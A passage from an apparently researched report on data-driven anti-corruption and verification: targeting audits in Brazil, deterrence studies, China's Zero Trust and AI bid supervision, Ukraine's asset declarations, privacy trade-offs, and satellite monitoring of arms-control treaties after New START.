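| Method of choosing | Audited towns found corrupt | Corrupt towns found per year | Yearly audit chance for a corrupt town |
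|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 46.6% | 95 | 3.6% |
| Highest predicted risk | 85.6% | 174 | 6.7% |
| Highest predicted risk within each party | 83.6% | 170 | 6.5% |

Targeting finds 84 percent more corrupt towns with the same number of audits, which the published article describes as "almost twice as many". The text of the working paper gives the total as 168 towns, but its table implies 174. Alternatively, CGU could find the usual 95 with 111 audits, 45 percent fewer than it does now.

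All of these results are simulated, and CGU has never used the model to pick a town. The working papers report that the gains were statistically identical when the researchers kept each town's budgets together. That is surprising after such a large drop in the AUC, but possible, because the AUC measures the whole ranking while the policy uses only the top 4 percent. Ash and colleagues have published their data and code, so other researchers could check the result.

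The 6.7 percent in the last column also needs care, because targeting distributes audits differently from the lottery. At the rate of corruption the lottery audits found, about 2,600 of Brazil's municipalities would count as corrupt. The lottery gives each of them the same small chance of an audit, while targeting guarantees an audit for 174 and rules one out for the other 2,400 or so. If mayors can guess which group their town is in, the audits give those in the first group a strong reason to stop stealing but give the others no reason to.

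A lottery is also a weak baseline, as Ash and colleagues acknowledge. Experienced auditors can probably choose which governments to audit better than chance, but there was no Brazilian data on how much better.

### Trials outside the simulation

Nobody seems to have run a field trial in which a model chose some of a country's corruption audits. The closest is a trial with tax audits in Senegal. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares two halves of the country's annual audit programme, one chosen by tax inspectors and the other by a transparent risk-scoring formula. For desk audits, the inspectors and the formula each chose 45 percent, and the remaining 10 percent were chosen at random, according to *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), an earlier paper on the experiment.

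Bachas and colleagues report that the formula's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' and uncovered 47 percent less evasion. Another version of the paper puts the shortfall at 89 percent, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The formula's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers calculate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They point to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data.

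The Senegalese trial concerned taxpayers, and Brazilian budgets provide much richer data than most tax offices in poor countries have. But the trial tested two things the Brazilian simulation had to assume: that staff would carry out the audits a computer picked, and that the alternative way of picking audits was no better than chance.

Brazil has moved towards targeting with a simpler tool. CGU (2015) issued an ordinance that August allowing it to choose governments by public lottery or by a "vulnerability matrix". The matrix had 12 indicators in four groups, including economic and social development and the size of past transfers, according to *Ribeirão das Neves entra em programa de ficalização de repasses*, a news report from one of the municipalities it selected. CGU (2016) still used the lottery to draw 70 municipalities for the programme's third cycle. Comparing what auditors found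 in the towns chosen by each method would test how well targeting works, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Auditing parties at equal rates

Mayors can't easily accuse auditors of a grudge when a lottery picks the towns to audit, but if officials or their software pick them, the mayors of those towns will ask whether they were chosen for their party. Ash and colleagues compared the five parties that ran the most municipalities and found that choosing towns purely by predicted corruption risk would mean auditing some parties' towns much more often than others'. Part of the difference reflected actual corruption, because the lottery audits had found more of it under some parties. The model's error also contributed, since it underestimated the risk in towns run by the centrist PMDB.

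Their remedy keeps the predictions but changes how the agency uses them. The agency would rank towns separately within each party and audit the same share of each list. Compared with pure targeting, mayors from the PTB and DEM parties would face fewer audits and PMDB mayors would face more. The agency would miss about four more corrupt towns a year (last row of the table), a difference that is not statistically significant.

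That is a small sacrifice if it persuades parliament to accept the system. But equal audit rates are only one kind of fairness, and they can leave corrupt mayors in different parties with different chances of being exposed. Suppose two parties each run 1,000 towns, of which 300 are corrupt in the first party and 600 in the second. The agency audits 40 towns from each party and finds corruption in 34 of each group. A corrupt mayor then has an 11 percent chance of being exposed in the first party, but less than 6 percent in the second.

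The rule also does not correct other imbalances, such as those between regions, and Ash and colleagues warn that correcting for party could make some of them worse. It does not stop a government from choosing afterwards which findings to prosecute.

### Why some audits should stay random

If CGU audited only the towns that the model ranked highest, it would get new labels only from those towns. Suppose mayors in low-ranked towns began stealing through a new kind of consultancy contract. Auditors wouldn't visit, so they wouldn't find the contracts, and next year's model would rank the same towns low again. The hit rate among audited towns could stay at 86 percent, and the agency would think that all was well. Without audits of low-ranked towns, it could also no longer estimate the base rate or the model's recall.

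Random audits solve this problem, and they leave every mayor some risk of being audited. Ash and colleagues recommend keeping some for both reasons but do not say how many, because the best mix depends on how strongly each kind of audit deters. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many corrupt towns a mix would miss. If CGU drew 40 of its 203 audits by lot and targeted the rest, it would find about 158 corrupt towns a year, compared with 174 if it targeted them all. That is still two-thirds more than a pure lottery would find. One year's 40 random audits would give a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on the base rate, but the agency could pool several years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studies the same trade-off at the US tax authority, which wants audits that bring in money but also needs an estimate for all taxpayers.

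Keeping the model's formula secret can partly substitute for choosing audits at random. If CGU published the weights, officials would know which budget items attract attention. They might give up schemes they cannot hide elsewhere, but they could move the others to different budget lines. If CGU kept the weights secret, mayors could still learn from who gets audited, and the public could not check the model for bias. For these reasons, Ash and colleagues say their simulated gains are probably an upper bound on the long-run deterrent effect. They also say that mayors who realise they have low scores might steal more.

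### Whether audits deter

Economists' standard account of deterrence goes back to a 1968 article by Gary Becker. In its simplest form, an official who cares only about money will steal when

G > p × s × F

where G is the gain and the other side is the expected penalty described earlier, with p for the chance of detection, s for the chance of punishment after it and F for the size of the penalty. F can include a lost career as well as a fine. Take a theft worth R$100,000 and suppose that punishment always follows detection. With a 3.6 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed about R$2.8 million to deter. At 6.7 percent, R$1.5 million is enough. But if only one finding in five leads to a penalty, the figure at 6.7 percent rises to about R$7.5 million, and the gain from better targeting is gone. (The real chances are somewhat higher, because each audit looks back over several years.)

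Olken's road experiment in Indonesia is the strongest evidence that the chance of an audit matters. Raising that chance by 96 percentage points cut missing spending by 8.5 percentage points. Targeting audits in Brazil would raise a corrupt town's average chance of being audited by about 3 points. If the effect were proportional, missing spending would fall by about 0.3 points. Nobody knows whether it is proportional, and penalties differ between the two countries, but the comparison suggests that redirecting a small number of audits will deter much less corruption than adding many more. Ash and colleagues report that Zamboni and Litschig (2018) found that a higher audit risk could reduce corruption in Brazil.

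Audits can also change behaviour after the auditors leave. The Brazilian lottery sometimes drew the same town twice, and Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used these repeats to find that an audit reduces later corruption in the same town. According to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by the Brazilian research institute IDP, their data cover 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so nearly 300 of the audits were repeats. Because chance decided which towns had already been audited, this is good evidence that the audits caused the reduction.

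Ash and colleagues traced the effect of audits year by year, using their model's predictions as the measure of corruption. Across all audited towns, the predicted probability of corruption fell by about 3 percentage points in the year of the audit. Estimates for later years were similar or smaller and no longer statistically significant. In towns where auditors had found corruption, the fall reached 11 points after two years and 18 after five.

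The larger numbers are less reliable than the small one. Auditors are more likely to find corruption in a town during an unusually bad spell, and bad spells tend to end anyway. The comparison across all towns avoids this problem because the lottery chose which ones to audit. The measure comes from budgets, so a mayor who switched to a kind of theft that leaves no trace in them would appear to have reformed. The researchers say they cannot rule this out.

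Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe (2016) found that audits of Puerto Rico's municipalities reduced corruption in the short run by making mayors more answerable to voters, but the effect did not last. Elections seem to matter in Brazil too. Audits there had a larger effect where the mayor had won narrowly, and other research found that mayors lost votes when audits exposed scandals. Ferraz and Finan (2011) found that second-term mayors, who cannot run again, stole $55,000 more on average than first-term mayors. Berkowitz, Lu and Wu (2019) recount in *What Makes Local Governments More Accountable?* that this gap disappeared in places with a local newspaper or radio station.

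Berkowitz and colleagues studied China, where voters cannot remove local leaders. In January 2012 the country made 100 of its roughly 2,800 counties publish data on their finances, rules and services and open online channels for complaints. Annual audits then found less mismanagement in these counties, with its value falling by more than one-sixth of a standard deviation relative to other counties. Public investment rose, and the leaders' chances of promotion increased by over seven percentage points. Posts about corruption on the social network Weibo also rose sharply. The researchers conclude that superiors used citizens' complaints to watch county leaders more closely.

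Provinces chose the counties partly for the quality of their websites and the stability of their finances, so the counties were not typical. The researchers adjusted for the selection criteria and argue that the remaining differences were as good as random. They also found smaller declines in other signs of bribery, such as companies' entertainment spending. The effect of publication is hard to separate from that of extra attention to a pilot scheme, because the researchers assume that higher officials also watched the counties more closely through ordinary supervision.

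In all of these studies, people did the checking and someone could penalize officials for what they found. A model that only chooses where auditors go could have similar effects if the audits still happen and the reports still reach voters or superiors. The studies provide much less evidence about a system that only sends an alert to an office. They also can't show how officials behave when they know that software reads every transaction. The closest comparison is the Indonesian villages that were certain of an audit, but people there expected human auditors from the government.

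### When officials do less

Monitoring can also make honest officials more cautious. In *Frightened Mandarins*, Wang studied China's anti-corruption campaign between 2012 and 2017, using records of more than 545,000 land auctions. Inspection teams reached different places at different times, so Wang could compare changes in local land bureaus after an inspection with changes in bureaus not yet inspected. After inspections, officials proposed substantially less land for auction.

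Land sales are a notorious source of bribes in China, but Wang concluded from arrest data and land prices that a fall in corruption was unlikely to explain the drop in land offered for auction. Wang proposes instead that officials routinely bend rules to get work done, such as by borrowing from one project's budget to finish another, or filling in forms carelessly because there are too many of them. The inspectors enforced party discipline and formal procedure as well as looking for bribes, so even officials who had taken no bribes had reason to avoid attention. Wang found similar effects on tax collection and environmental regulation.

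The campaign may also have changed who wanted the jobs. For each additional senior official under investigation in a province, civil servants recruited there that year reported 22 percent fewer college activities than average, according to *The Impact of Anticorruption Enforcement on China's Entry-Level Civil Servants*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Recruits from poorer families also became less common. The summary suggests that the crackdown cut off informal income, so able or poorer candidates looked for better pay elsewhere.

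China's campaign was unusually broad and severe, and Wang accepts that its effects may be stronger than they would be in a democracy. In one of the two Chinese studies, investment rose in counties that had to publish data and answer complaints. In the other, land bureaus slowed down when inspectors could punish any breach of procedure. The kind of oversight could plausibly explain the different results, but the settings are too dissimilar to prove it.

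Automated checks could easily resemble the inspections. Software finds a missing form or an unusual payment far more easily than a bribe, and many of the officials it flags will be honest. If each flag means weeks of explanations or a mark on a personnel file, an official is safest buying what everyone else buys, from the usual supplier, or buying nothing. False alarms then distort what officials buy as well as wasting auditors' time, and an agency that measures only the corruption it catches will not notice the distortion.

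## Cross-checking officials' wealth, relatives and decisions

An official can keep every tender file in order and still take a bribe, such as a flat registered in a sister's name. Some monitoring systems therefore start with the official rather than the contract. They combine database records of the official's income, property, bank accounts, relatives and decisions, and flag inconsistencies.

The wealth test is simple bookkeeping. For any one year,

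unexplained wealth = rise in savings + large purchases + living costs − income − gifts − new loans

Suppose an official earns 40,000 euros, borrows 10,000, adds 25,000 to a savings account, buys a car for 30,000 and spends 15,000 on living costs. The official has spent or saved 70,000 euros but can account for only 50,000, so 20,000 is unexplained. The gap could come from a bribe or from an inheritance that the official forgot to declare. This comparison also depends on an honest declaration of what the official already owned, because someone who falsely claims to keep 200,000 euros in cash at home can use it to explain several years of later purchases.

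The test for decisions checks whether the official approved contracts, permits or land sales that benefited a relative's firm. Both tests depend on matching records of the same person across databases.

### Matching names across databases

Programs use record linkage to work out whether two records refer to the same person. The British platform SNAP also uses it on companies. The program first puts names, dates and addresses into a common format. It then groups records that share something, such as a birth year, because comparing 50,000 officials with 400,000 company owners one by one would take 20 billion comparisons. Within each group, it compares the other fields, allowing for small differences in spelling, and gives each pair a score. High-scoring pairs count as matches, and a person should check doubtful pairs.

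The standard way of scoring goes back to a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. Each field that agrees adds

weight = log₂(m / u)

where m is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to one person, and u is the chance that it agrees when they belong to two different people. If m is 0.95, agreement on a name that one person in 2,000 has adds 10.9 points. Agreement on a name that one person in a million has adds 19.9. A program that treats all matching names alike will make most of its mistakes about people with common names.

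In a hypothetical country of 10 million adults, 400,000 own a company. The government wants to know which of its 50,000 officials are among them. To keep the sums simple, assume that every name belongs to one adult in 2,000, that birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, that officials own companies as often as everyone else and that the records contain no typing errors. Each official then shares a name with about 200 company owners.

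| Fields that must agree | True matches | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 2,000 | 10 million | 0.02% |
| Name and birth year | 2,000 | 200,000 | 1% |
| Name and full birth date | 2,000 | about 550 | 78% |

Even with a full birth date, more than one match in five is to the wrong person. Checking five relatives of each official as well would raise the number of false matches from 550 to about 3,300. A correct match often shows no wrongdoing, since many countries let officials own companies.

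A national identity number removes most of these errors, so a system with access to protected state databases can do far more than one that relies on public lists. The number helps less with money abroad, because foreign records usually spell Chinese names in Latin letters, and 王伟 and 王薇 both become Wang Wei. It also doesn't connect an official to a friend who secretly holds shares for them. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, a China Daily article (Yang, 2026), describes the case of Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, who kept more than 83 percent of the illicit gains abroad through associates. Investigators compared decades of Li's work records with project documents and personal connections. This is also record linkage, but they seem to have used it to build a case against someone they already suspected.

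### Zero Trust

China was early to try the full version of this cross-checking. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies built a system that its researchers called "Zero Trust". It could draw on more than 150 protected central and local government databases, according to the South China Morning Post article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019).

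Disciplinary officials first spent many hours marking unusual items in the data to train the system on their experience of past cases. The system then mapped each official's social ties and looked for events such as a jump in bank savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of the official, a relative or a friend. It estimated how likely each event was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities if the likelihood passed a set level. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built the road it received money for. A researcher on the project said the system was usually right but gave poor explanations of its conclusions, so a human had to work closely with it.

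The experiment covered 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country. Most were poor and remote, so the officials who could steal the most were largely excluded from the start. Another researcher said the experiment was limited in this way to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful.

Chen reports that Zero Trust had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012, or about 290 for each place that used the system, for offences including embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Over roughly the same years, the Party disciplined more than 1.4 million people nationwide, or about 500 for each of China's 2,800 or so counties. The comparison is crude, because the national figure includes central agencies and cases from every source, but it gives no evidence that Zero Trust was unusually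 good at detecting offences. Nobody published the number of alerts or false alarms, so the system's precision is unknown.

The light penalties were partly deliberate. Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Ningxiang, one of the few places still using the system in 2019, said its main purpose was to "save" officials at an early stage of corruption. A superior might phone an official about spending that looked odd before the sums grew. This could prevent serious crime with little effort, but it also lets superiors protect their friends by warning them privately while reporting their enemies.

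By then Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, had switched Zero Trust off. A researcher suggested that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", and the local authorities did not reply to Chen's questions. Officials probably did not want the system to catch them. In Xiushui county, where the system was still running, officials also raised a reasonable objection, that no law or regulation authorised a computer to search such sensitive databases. A disciplinary official there said that no officials were willing to hand over the data but that they usually did "with a bit of pressure". Such an arrangement lasts only as long as someone chooses to keep applying the pressure. The researchers saw little or no hope of a national rollout.

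### The 2026 push

Seven years later, the push is coming from the national leadership. In January 2026 the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's top anti-corruption body, called for building a digital supervision system faster and using it strictly within the rules and the law. *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*, from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, translates the communiqué. It puts political supervision first among the year's tasks, which includes protecting the authority of the leadership around Xi Jinping. The same databases could serve that aim, and factions have long used anti-corruption drives against their rivals.

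The communiqué also named bidding as a field for big-data supervision and AI. *整治招投标领域腐败，中央纪委出手了* (2026), an article in the magazine China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊), calls this a change from earlier years. Disciplinary inspectors at the customs service responded in July with 65 screening models covering the stages before, during and after a tender. In the southern city of Nanning, investigators compared project data from state-owned companies and traced the anomalies to several executives who had interfered in the award of contracts, according to *促进监督治理深度融合* (2026), an article in the disciplinary commission's newspaper, 中国纪检监察报.

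Academics want the checks to reach further into private life. Yang quotes Liu Yi, of the University of International Business and Economics, who calls for platforms that would analyse capital flows, shareholdings and kinship across departments to expose shadow companies. Such platforms would closely resemble Zero Trust.

On 10 February 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and seven other agencies issued guidelines on AI in public bidding. *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding* (Zhu 2026) reports 20 uses across six stages, from drafting a tender to supervising the finished award. Selected provinces and cities are to start with the most important uses by the end of 2026, with wider use across the country by the end of 2027. Reuters reports that the systems should also supervise the decisions of bid-scoring committees and should pass clues about bid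 rigging to disciplinary and law enforcement authorities. A flagged tender can therefore lead to an investigation of the people involved.

Some of the early results from language models are less novel than they sound. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), a commentary from the Singaporean research school RSIS, describes how inspectors in the city of Suihua used the Chinese model DeepSeek on old-age subsidy data and found three dead people still receiving payments. An ordinary database query could find them by comparing a list of payments with a list of deaths. The commentary also reports that DeepSeek traced a bribery network through 20 shell companies in 72 hours instead of three months. That would be more impressive, but the commentary gives no details that would let anyone check the comparison.

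The harder problem is usually getting the lists. Fengjie county, in Chongqing, built a platform in 2021 to monitor village finances and subsidies. Chongqing Daily (2024) reports that it covered 392 villages and communities and found nearly 10,000 anomalies, but departments often withheld the data it needed or updated them late. The county's disciplinary commission had to call the departments together repeatedly and tell them not to treat data as their own property. *数智赋能纪检监察监督的现实困境与优化路径* (王 and 李, 2026), a Chinese journal article on digital supervision, also describes friction between digital rules and how organisations actually run. Local leaders could refuse Zero Trust fairly easily. A central Party priority will be harder to refuse, though they can still supply bad data.

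### Zhejiang's system and the Feng Jiang case

Zhejiang, a rich coastal province, has the best-known system. Its flag on the Jiangshan lighting tender led investigators to Feng Jiang, the local official later convicted of bribery. According to 吕, investigators then used the system to recheck other projects involving Feng and the other suspects, and found more problems. Projects involving known suspects are much more likely to involve wrongdoing, so flags from the second search were probably much more reliable than those from the first.

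Feng's remarks give conflicting evidence about deterrence. Feng said once that he or she had assumed nobody would discover a secret arrangement between two people, and another time mentioned having worried that the data would expose it. Feng made both remarks after being caught, and the worry did not prevent the bribe.

The figures that circulate for the whole province come from *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, Xiong's approving commentary on China's anti-corruption AI. Xiong writes that officials analysed more than 1,000 past cases and used them to build over 2,900 models, each testing for a particular pattern. The system draws on 153 other systems and 6.4 billion pieces of data. It has issued 198,000 red alerts, of which 73 percent have been verified, and 1.409 billion yuan in losses has been recovered.

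Xiong names no source for the last three figures, and no known official publication gives them, so it is unclear who counted, over what period, or what "verified" means. Xiong says the department concerned must respond to each alert and report the result. If those departments also decide whether an alert was right, they are assessing their own work. Xiong is also unreliable on Zero Trust, saying that "several provinces" suspended it when the three places Chen names are all in the same province.

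If the figures are right, most verified alerts were presumably for small overpayments, missing paperwork or minor breaches of procedure. About 145,000 verified alerts and 1.409 billion yuan work out to an average of less than 10,000 yuan per alert, a fiftieth of the bribe in the Jiangshan case. A precision of 73 percent is easy to believe for such minor problems, but it would be little evidence of how well the system finds bribery.

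Zhejiang is extending its monitoring to the experts who score bids. *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (吉, 2026), a Zhejiang Daily article, describes a system that the province plans to use in all water project tenders by the end of 2026. More than 30 specialists spent about half a year turning their knowledge into over 2,000 review rules. For one river project, the software checked each bid against 122 formal requirements in under ten seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a human. It also assesses the technical plans, but the experts give the marks.

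In a pilot, the experts' marks differed from the software's by 5.1 percent on average, and the gap had shrunk by more than three-quarters. Officials present this as a success because an expert who has taken a bribe will find it harder to give a friend's firm an inflated mark. But the province also reviews large deviations and adds them to its supervision and credit records for experts. This gives honest experts a reason to match the software's marks even when they think it is wrong. The chief engineer of a provincial design institute warns that the software may undervalue original designs because they lie outside its historical data, and bidders can use AI to write the sort of plan it marks highly. Closer agreement therefore shows that the experts are following the software. Finding out whether they are choosing better bids would require checking the finished projects.

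National and provincial officials also describe the roles of people and AI differently. Zhu reports that a spokesperson for the planning agency spoke of moving to "AI-led review with human assistance". Zhejiang officials say that AI assists and experts decide, because Chinese law makes the evaluation committee responsible for the result.

Investigations can also change behaviour that the databases do not record. Wang Conghu, a procurement researcher at Renmin University, told 凤凰网 that some public bodies had begun to worry about even normal meetings with companies. Officials can also take bribes in forms that bank and property records do not cover. A former department head at China's securities regulator took 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether, at one point worth over 60 million yuan.

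### Ukraine's asset declarations

In Ukraine, unlike in China, the law requires officials to supply the information themselves and lets the public read most of it. Since 2016 officials have filed electronic declarations of their own and their close family members' income, property, vehicles, cash, bank accounts and business interests. The National Agency on Corruption Prevention automatically compares each declaration with state registers of property, vehicles, companies and taxes. Each mismatch adds to a risk score, which the agency uses to choose which declarations its staff examine in full.

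A declaration is useful even when it is false, because prosecutors who cannot prove who paid for an official's villa can still prove that the official owned it and left it out. Ukrainian law makes a large enough omission a crime in itself, and smaller ones can bring a fine or disciplinary action. The automated check is good at finding property in the official's own name but much worse at finding a house held in the name of a mother-in-law who lives elsewhere. Journalists have found many such cases by visiting the houses and asking the neighbours.

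In February 2019 the Constitutional Court struck down the offence of illicit enrichment, which covers wealth that an official cannot explain, and investigators had to close dozens of cases. Parliament passed a new version later that year. In October 2020 the court struck down the penalty for false declarations and much of the agency's power to check them, while the agency was examining the declarations of some of the court's judges. More cases collapsed. Parliament restored the system that December, with lighter penalties at first.

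After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine suspended compulsory filing and closed the register, partly to protect officials in danger. In September 2023 parliament voted to bring back the declarations but keep them hidden from the public for another year. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition against the delay, President Zelensky vetoed the bill, and the register reopened that December. Ukraine's court and parliament acted in public, and voters and foreign lenders could press them to change course, whereas local governments in Hunan could switch off Zero Trust without giving a reason.

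### Serenata de Amor

A small group of programmers started the Brazilian project Serenata de Amor in 2016 with crowdfunded money, and volunteers helped write the code. The project had no legal powers and no access to bank records. It focused only on the expense claims of members of the Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house. Each deputy could claim more than R$30,000 a month for costs such as flights, fuel and meals, and the Chamber published the claims.

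The group's program, Rosie, used simple tests to look for meals that cost far more than usual at similar restaurants, receipts from companies that had already closed, and days on which a deputy had apparently spent money in places too far apart to visit in one day. The tax number on each receipt identified the company, which avoided most of the trouble with common names. Anyone could look up the flagged claims on a companion website. Rosie also posted flagged claims on Twitter and asked readers to help check them.

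In January 2017 volunteers checked a batch of flagged claims by hand and reported more than 600 of them to the Chamber. The reported claims involved over 200 deputies but totaled less than R$400,000, or roughly R$600 per claim. Some deputies paid the money back, but no deputy appears to have lost a seat over one of Rosie's flags. Many reports produced no visible result, because the Chamber's staff mainly checked that the paperwork was in order and left deputies to vouch for the expense itself.

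That is a small return in money, but the project cost very little and monitored national legislators, whom Zero Trust's designers would have taken care to avoid. Anyone could also read Rosie's code and see why it had flagged a claim. Its weakness was that the people it monitored controlled the only office that could order a repayment. The main sanction left was embarrassment, and a deputy with a safe seat can withstand news coverage of an expensive meal.

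### Officials' privacy

People who take public office give up some privacy, because voters cannot judge whether a minister has a conflict of interest without knowing what the minister owns. In *Wypych v. Poland* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a local councillor's complaint about having to publish a declaration of assets online. The court accepted that the public had a legitimate interest in local politicians' finances and that online publication served that interest.

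Relatives have a stronger claim to privacy than officials, since they did not seek office. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice objected to publishing named details online about the spouse or partner of someone required to declare interests. It pointed out that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. But officials can easily evade a system that ignores relatives, as the flat registered to a sister shows.

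Much of this conflict disappears if investigators can see more than the public. Investigators need identity numbers, bank balances and family ties, but the public can usually manage with the official's name, main assets and business interests, without home addresses or children's names. Ukraine's public register already hides addresses and identity numbers.

An investigator with confidential access to any official's bank account can also look up a rival's or a journalist's, so somebody has to monitor the searches. The AI specialist Guo Tao, whom 吕 interviewed, recommends strict permissions and a complete record of every operation. Such an audit log, which stores what a system was asked, what it answered and what it did, is a safeguard only if someone outside the investigating agency reads it. Yang Weidong, a law professor quoted in China Daily, argues that China's digital supervision must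 also comply with the country's Personal Information Protection Law and have clear limits on its use.

If a program confuses an official with a namesake, the official may lose a promotion and never learn why. Investigators should confirm a person's identity before they open bank records, tell the official about a discrepancy before they record it as misconduct, and delete flags that turn out to be wrong. Early notice can give a guilty official time to move money, so in serious cases a judge could allow investigators to delay it.

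## Verifying arms-control agreements from satellites and sensors

States that limit their weapons by treaty agree in advance what each may inspect, and use their own satellites and other sensors to check the rest. They do this because nobody can order Russia or the United States to hand over a missile the way a disciplinary inspector in Zhejiang can order a company to hand over its tender file.

### How much cheating matters

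A country can verify a treaty without finding every hidden weapon. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the physicist Allan Krass concluded that the only workable standard is to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Ten extra single-warhead missiles would add less than 1 percent to an arsenal of 1,550 deployed warheads and would not save the cheating state from retaliation. Five hundred extra warheads might change the other side's plans, but loading them onto missiles would probably take many months. Monitors therefore need to detect large violations quickly but can take longer to find small ones.

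Governments disagree about which treaty violations are significant. Krass observed that arguments about verification are often really about military doctrine. A government that thinks even a small lead in warheads brings political advantage will insist on catching small violations, and may reject a treaty that another government considers easy to verify.

Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering information, from verification, which is a political judgement about whether the other side has complied. Ifft argues that no one can certify that a country has no hidden weapons. In Iraq, inspectors had unlimited access and Scud missiles are large, yet it took a long time to convince people that none were left. Ifft also thinks the response to violations is probably the weakest part of verification. Auditors have similar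 trouble getting anyone punished.

The US State Department applied this standard in January 2023, when Russia was refusing inspections. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the department could no longer verify the exact number of Russian warheads, but judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022 and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant.

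### What New START provided and what ended with it

New START was the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). Each side used three kinds of monitoring to check that the other complied.

Twice a year, the two governments exchanged data on the number, type and location of their weapons, and they notified each other of changes in between. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Each side could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, the hosts showed them its front section under a cover, and the inspectors counted the bumps to check the declared number of warheads. Satellites and other intelligence, known in treaties as national technical means, covered the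 rest of the country, and each side promised not to obstruct them.

These methods worked best together. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* gives the example of mobile missiles, which are hard to count because they move. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so US satellites could watch it leave, and inspectors could later read its identifier at a base. In roughly the treaty's first decade, the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

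Most of this had ended before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty's limits and its ban on obstructing satellites ended when it expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the two countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if both loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, but it considers a full build-up highly unlikely.

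The three years without Russian data were an unplanned test of remote monitoring. The United States found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but its report for 2024 said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. US intelligence could apparently rule out a large breach without inspectors, but could not determine whether a small one had occurred.

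No replacement is close. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but apparently never formally answered. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no timetable.

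### From a satellite pass to an analyst's desk

Image analysis starts with tasking, in which an operator chooses a place, a sensor and a time. A satellite in low orbit passes over a site at predictable times, and adding satellites shortens the revisit time, the gap between observations. Monthly images are enough to detect the construction of an underground missile silo, but detecting the loading of a missile requires far more frequent images. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) cites an estimate from 2000 that crews took about 12 hours to load a Russian SS-18.

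Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. The best commercial satellites now reach 25 centimetres or better, and some companies can photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres, according to *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026). Sixteen years earlier, the best affordable images had a resolution of about a metre.

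Unlike optical satellites, those with synthetic aperture radar can image the ground through clouds and in the dark. The satellite sends out microwave pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into one picture, as if a single huge antenna had recorded them. Korda compares this to walking along a slatted fence at night, shining a torch through each gap and piecing together the whole scene. Radar is especially good at detecting metal objects such as vehicles.

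The resolution needed depends on the question. The figures below are in metres and come from a 1996 US government table that Morić and Korda reproduce.

| Target | To detect it | To tell its general type | To tell its exact type | To describe its size and layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines and other vessels | 10–30 | 4.5–6 | 0.6–1.5 | 0.3–1 |
| Aircraft | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Missile sites | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
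| Vehicles | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

Commercial images are now sharp enough for every task in the first three columns of figures, but still not sharp enough to describe aircraft and vehicles in detail.

The second step is to detect objects, usually with a convolutional neural network, a classifier that passes small filters over an image. Its early layers respond to edges and corners, and later layers combine these into shapes such as wings or launch pads. The software cuts a large image into overlapping tiles, scores each one, then groups neighbouring tiles with high scores and flags the group.

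Next, software compares images from different passes. With optical images it can look for a new building or a missing aircraft. Radar allows a finer test called coherent change detection, which uses the phase of each echo, meaning the point in its cycle at which the wave returns. For a small patch of ground, the software calculates

coherence = |Σ a·b*| / √(Σ|a|² × Σ|b|²)

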